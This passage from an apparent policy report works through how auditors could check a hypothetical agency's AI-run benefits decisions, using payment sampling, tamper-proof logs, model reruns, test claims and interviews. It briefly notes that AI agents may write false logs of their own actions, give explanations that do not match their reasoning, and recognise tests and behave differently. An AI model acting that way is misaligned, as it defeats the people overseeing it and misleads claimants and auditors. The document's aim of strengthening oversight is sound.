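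Government ownership of prompts and logs would help auditors, because the agency could hardly claim that it lacked access to them. But ownership would not give auditors the underlying commercial model. If the hypothetical agency wants auditors to be able to rerun its decisions three years later, it should require this when it buys the system. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases, and it would be useful to include lessons on the terms of auditors' access.

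### Finding errors and missing claims

Suppose the hypothetical agency approves 800,000 of its million claims and refuses 200,000. The Treasury makes one payment for each approved claim. The auditors ask for an extract of all the year's claims and receive 980,000. The other 20,000, or 2%, are missing, but the auditors do not know this.

One AI system might have wrongly marked 20,000 claims as duplicates, and another might have removed all duplicates when it prepared the extract. The claims could therefore be missing even if nobody hid them.

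The agency also makes mistakes in the claims it does list. About 50,000 of the million claimants have a workplace pension, and the AI misreads the pension rule in a fifth of those cases. This produces 10,000 wrong decisions, an error rate of 1%.

The auditors pick 299 claims at random from the extract and decide each one again from the original evidence. The chance that any one claim is correct is 99%, so the chance that all 299 are correct is 0.99 to the power of 299, or about 5%. The auditors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

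If the auditors found no errors in the sample, they could be reasonably confident only that the error rate was below 1%, which could still mean thousands of wrong decisions. The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every error in the sample.

No sample from the extract, however large, can find the 20,000 claims that are missing from it.

To find those, they need to start with the Treasury's payments, pick 300 at random and look for the claim behind each one. If 2% of the paid claims are missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − 0.98^300, or about 99.8%, and on average they would find six. Finding six would suggest that between 0.7% and 4.3% of payments, or roughly 6,000 to 34,000, had no claim on file. This range is wide, but it is enough to show that the extract is unreliable.

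The 99.8% figure holds only if paid and refused claims are equally likely to be missing. If 18,400 of the 20,000 missing claims had been refused and 1,600 paid, only 0.2% of payments would lack a claim, and the auditors would have a 45% chance of finding such a payment.

| Payments with no claim on file | Number among 800,000 | Chance that 300 payments reveal at least one | Payments needed for a 95% chance |
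|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16,000 | 99.8% | 149 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,600 | 45% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 26% | 2,995 |

If the Treasury and the agency use the same reference numbers, a computer can compare all 800,000 payments with the extract in minutes, so the auditors can find gaps without sampling. But a matching number shows only that an entry exists. Someone still has to open a sample of the files and check that each one contains a real claim.

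The auditors should collect the complete list of claims, with a digital fingerprint of each file, before they reveal which 300 payments they are tracing. A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents, and any later change to the file gives a different code. Otherwise, because an AI system can write a convincing case file in seconds, the agency could produce any missing files before handing them over.

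### Finding refused claims

The Treasury's list is no help in finding missing refusals, so the auditors need a list of applicants from somewhere other than the agency.

The auditors could survey the public and look in the extract for people who had been refused. In a country of 50 million adults where one million people applied, a random survey of 20,000 adults would find about 400 applicants, of whom about 80 would have been refused. If 2% of refusals were missing from the extract, the chance of finding at least one missing person would be 80%. If 18,400 of the 200,000 refusals (9.2%) were missing, the chance would be over 99.9%.

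At an assumed $40 per person, this survey would cost $800,000, nearly all of it spent on people who had never applied. It also relies on memory, and someone who gave up halfway through the form may sincerely remember applying. People who are homeless or don't speak the language well are harder to reach, and the agency may also be more likely to lose their claims. Advice charities could supply some of these cases cheaply, but their clients are not a random sample.

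It would be better for another organisation to receive the applications. A separate government website could give each applicant a numbered receipt before passing the claim on, and the auditors could then compare its million receipts with the agency's 980,000 claims. This would cost little once the website existed, but it would work only if the agency's AI systems could not edit the receipts.

Each of the following five methods adds something that samples, payments and receipts cannot provide.

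### Direct access to the live database

With their own account, the auditors could count the claims in the database. If they found one million, they could look up the 20,000 missing from the extract to see what those claims had in common.

The account itself costs almost nothing. The larger expense is likely to be staff who can understand the database, especially if AI systems designed it and keep changing it. The auditors would also have to write their own queries, because if they asked the agency's AI assistant to run the searches, they would again be relying on the agency's answers. The objections from the Homeland Security dispute, such as privacy and security, would apply here too.

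The auditors would still depend on whoever issued the account. At this agency, an AI system might manage all permissions, and it could apply the same faulty duplicate filter to the auditors' view. The auditors can test for this by searching for claims they already know about, such as those behind the 300 payments. If the account hides 2% of paid claims, they have the same 99.8% chance of noticing.

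It would be safer for an office outside the agency, such as a central government IT office, to issue the account and give the auditors a copy of its settings, though the auditors would then be trusting that office instead. Old backups might reveal claims deleted from the live database, provided the agency could not alter the backups.

### Logs stored outside the agency

Logs might show that the agency received a claim on March 3, approved it on March 4, and marked it as a duplicate on March 9. If the agency immediately sends each entry to storage it cannot change, nobody there can alter the entries later.

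Storing the logs would cost little. If the text of the prompts, answers and actions took up one megabyte per claim, a year's logs for a million claims would fill one terabyte, which costs a few hundred dollars a year to keep at typical cloud prices. Scanned documents would take up more space. Protecting a second copy of a million people's personal details and paying people to analyse it would probably each cost much more than storing it.

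Who writes the logs matters more than where the agency stores them. If an AI agent logs its own actions, the entries may be false, and storing them outside the agency would not correct them. The auditors should prefer entries that other software creates automatically. The database can record every change to a claim, the Treasury's system can record every payment order, and the software that passes requests to the model can save the exact inputs and outputs.

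A model's explanation of its reasoning is weaker evidence than any of these, because researchers have found that such explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Auditors can check an explanation that a claimant "earned too much" against the payslip, but they should not assume that it was the real reason for the refusal.

The auditors also need to know whether the logs are complete. If the logging software numbers its entries in sequence, a missing number shows that an entry was deleted. An action that bypassed the software leaves no gap in the numbering, so the auditors should also check that every Treasury payment has a corresponding entry.

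### Rerunning the model on old claims

The auditors could rerun 1,000 old claims through a preserved copy of the model to test whether the decisions on file came from that model.

The answers may not match exactly, because many AI models can give different answers to the same input. The auditors would therefore run the 1,000 claims twice to see how many decisions change by chance. If 10 decisions change between the two runs, but 30 of the decisions on file differ from the first run, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Someone may have altered decisions afterwards, or the agency may have supplied the wrong version of the model or its instructions.

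A perfect match would not show that the decisions were right, because the model would misread the pension rule again. The archive also has to include original documents such as payslips, in case the AI misread an income and the agency recorded only the wrong figure.

The auditors can learn more by changing the claims. They could take 1,000 real cases and alter only the claimant's nationality, where the law makes it irrelevant. If the number of refusals rose from 200 to 260, they would have strong evidence that the model treated people differently because of their nationality, even if the agency never explained how the model worked.

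Running 1,000 claims twice would cost $2,000, assuming $1 per claim each time. Preserving everything the model used would be harder. An AI agent might have looked up a claimant in a tax database that has since changed, so the agency would need to save the result the agent received. The supplier would also have to keep the old version of the model available after customers had moved to newer ones. An agency could lose the means of rerunning past decisions if it had to drop a supplier suddenly for political reasons. Government Executive reported that by April 2026 the Trump administration had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software.

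If the model runs only on the supplier's computers, the auditors must trust the supplier to use the right version. They could reduce the risk by giving the model a fixed set of questions on the day the agency adopts it and repeating them at the audit. If the auditors had a copy of the weights, they could compare its digital fingerprint with the original's, as long as someone independent had recorded the original fingerprint.

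Research on outside audits of AI generally finds that auditors learn more when they can examine a model's inner workings, training data and documentation as well as send it questions. This deeper access can help them explain a failure or find failures that ordinary questions don't trigger. Benefits auditors have an advantage over many other testers because the law usually determines the right answer. For them, running the correct version of the model thousands of times might be more useful than having a copy of its weights, if they lack the skill to study them. A supplier could allow this in a secure facility without letting the auditors take the model away.

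### Test claims

The auditors could also invent claimants and submit claims to the live system. Because they would know the right answer to each claim in advance, they could check the decisions without any records from the agency.

Test claims are particularly useful for examining a known weak point. A random sample of 299 claims would include only about 15 people with workplace pensions. The auditors could instead submit 30 test claims that all involve such pensions. Since the system misreads the rule in a fifth of these cases, they would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one error. They would learn that the problem exists, but not how many real people it affects, because they chose the cases themselves.

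The test costs very little in computing but takes work to prepare. Each invented person needs an address, a bank account and a plausible history in other agencies' databases. The auditors need legal protection, since lying on a benefit claim is normally a crime, and they have to return any money they receive. Every official who helps create the false records might also tell the agency about the test.

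They would also be assuming that the system did not recognise the tests. Researchers have found that AI models can sometimes recognise tests and may behave differently as a result. An invented claimant who has no medical history and earns exactly $1,000 a month might be easy to spot. If the system examined unusual claims more carefully, test claims would get better decisions than real ones, even without any intention to deceive.

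It might also refuse an invented claimant because it had correctly detected a false identity. The auditors could not count that as an error.

The auditors could make the tests more realistic by basing them on real claims, or by recruiting volunteers who were about to apply anyway. They should then compare the results with their reviews of real cases. If the system made no mistakes in 300 test claims about pensions but misread the rule in a fifth of real pension claims, they should stop relying on the test claims.

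### Interviews with claimants and staff

Interviews with claimants can provide facts that the agency's systems may never have held. A claimant can show the auditors the payslip that the AI misread, or a letter that never reached the file. The auditors should choose interviewees from the Treasury's payment records and the survey of applicants, because choosing from the extract would exclude anyone whose claim was missing from it.

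If each case took six hours to arrange, conduct and check, 299 cases would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly one auditor's working year. Some people won't respond. If 60 of the 299 don't, the chance of finding an error that occurs in 1% of cases falls from 95% to about 91%, and even that assumes the people who respond are typical. The auditors also have to rely on people's honesty, since a claimant who hid a job from the agency may hide it from the auditors too.

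Interviewing all 40 staff might take two weeks. If asked open questions, staff can reveal things the auditors would not know to ask for, such as a second database, a fault that everyone works around, or a group of claims the agency handles separately. Such questions might have helped the UK's auditors discover the secret Afghan scheme.

But the staff may know little beyond what they have learned from the AI systems. If a manager says the error rate is 1%, the auditors should ask how she knows. If she read it in a report the AI wrote, her answer adds nothing to the report. Someone who answers complaints may be a better witness because she has heard from claimants directly.

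The agency also has fewer potential whistleblowers. In an agency with thousands of caseworkers, many people might notice that 20,000 claims had disappeared. Here, the auditors depend on 40 people, who may fear for their jobs and would be easy to identify if they spoke out.

### When auditors use the same supplier's AI

The auditors would probably use AI themselves, perhaps to read the files in their sample. They might well use the same supplier as the agency. Government Executive found that 102 entries in the federal inventory involved versions of Microsoft's Copilot. Eric Ueland, the White House nominee to lead GAO, said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025.

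GAO expects to use some commercial models too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2026) already lists a tool, built partly on a large language model, that searches the findings of other audits and helps staff assess the reliability of data.

Suppose the auditors check the 299 sampled claims with an AI tool from the same supplier as the agency's system. Like the AI reviewer in the earlier example of the UK benefits department, the tool makes the same mistake about pensions as the agency, and it detects only one in ten of the errors. The detectable error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finding at least one error falls from 95% to 26%. A sample of 2,995 claims would bring that chance back to 95%, but the auditors would then estimate an error rate of about 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%.

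GAO's rules for its own staff would help, though perhaps not enough. Its strategy requires a person to review AI-generated material before auditors use it, and the material must rest on sources that people can verify. It also states that AI "cannot replace first-hand evidence". But a reviewer who reads only the tool's summary may still miss the pension error if the summary seems sensible.

The auditors could measure the problem before relying on the tool. Human reviewers would decide 500 claims from the original evidence and find, say, 50 that the agency had decided wrongly. The tool would then check the same claims. If it found 45 of the 50 errors, it could be useful for sorting large numbers of cases. If it found five, it would be almost useless for this audit, even if it performed well elsewhere. The auditors could also try another supplier's tool on the same claims to see whether it missed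 the same errors. They would have to repeat the test whenever the agency or the supplier updated its model.

Sharing a supplier creates two other risks. The supplier might be able to see the auditors' questions and work out which decisions they were investigating, and it would have a commercial interest in a good result for its product. GAO plans to put standard terms in its AI contracts to protect its data. Auditors could also run a model on their own computers for the most sensitive work, though they would first have to check whether it made the same mistakes as the agency's AI.
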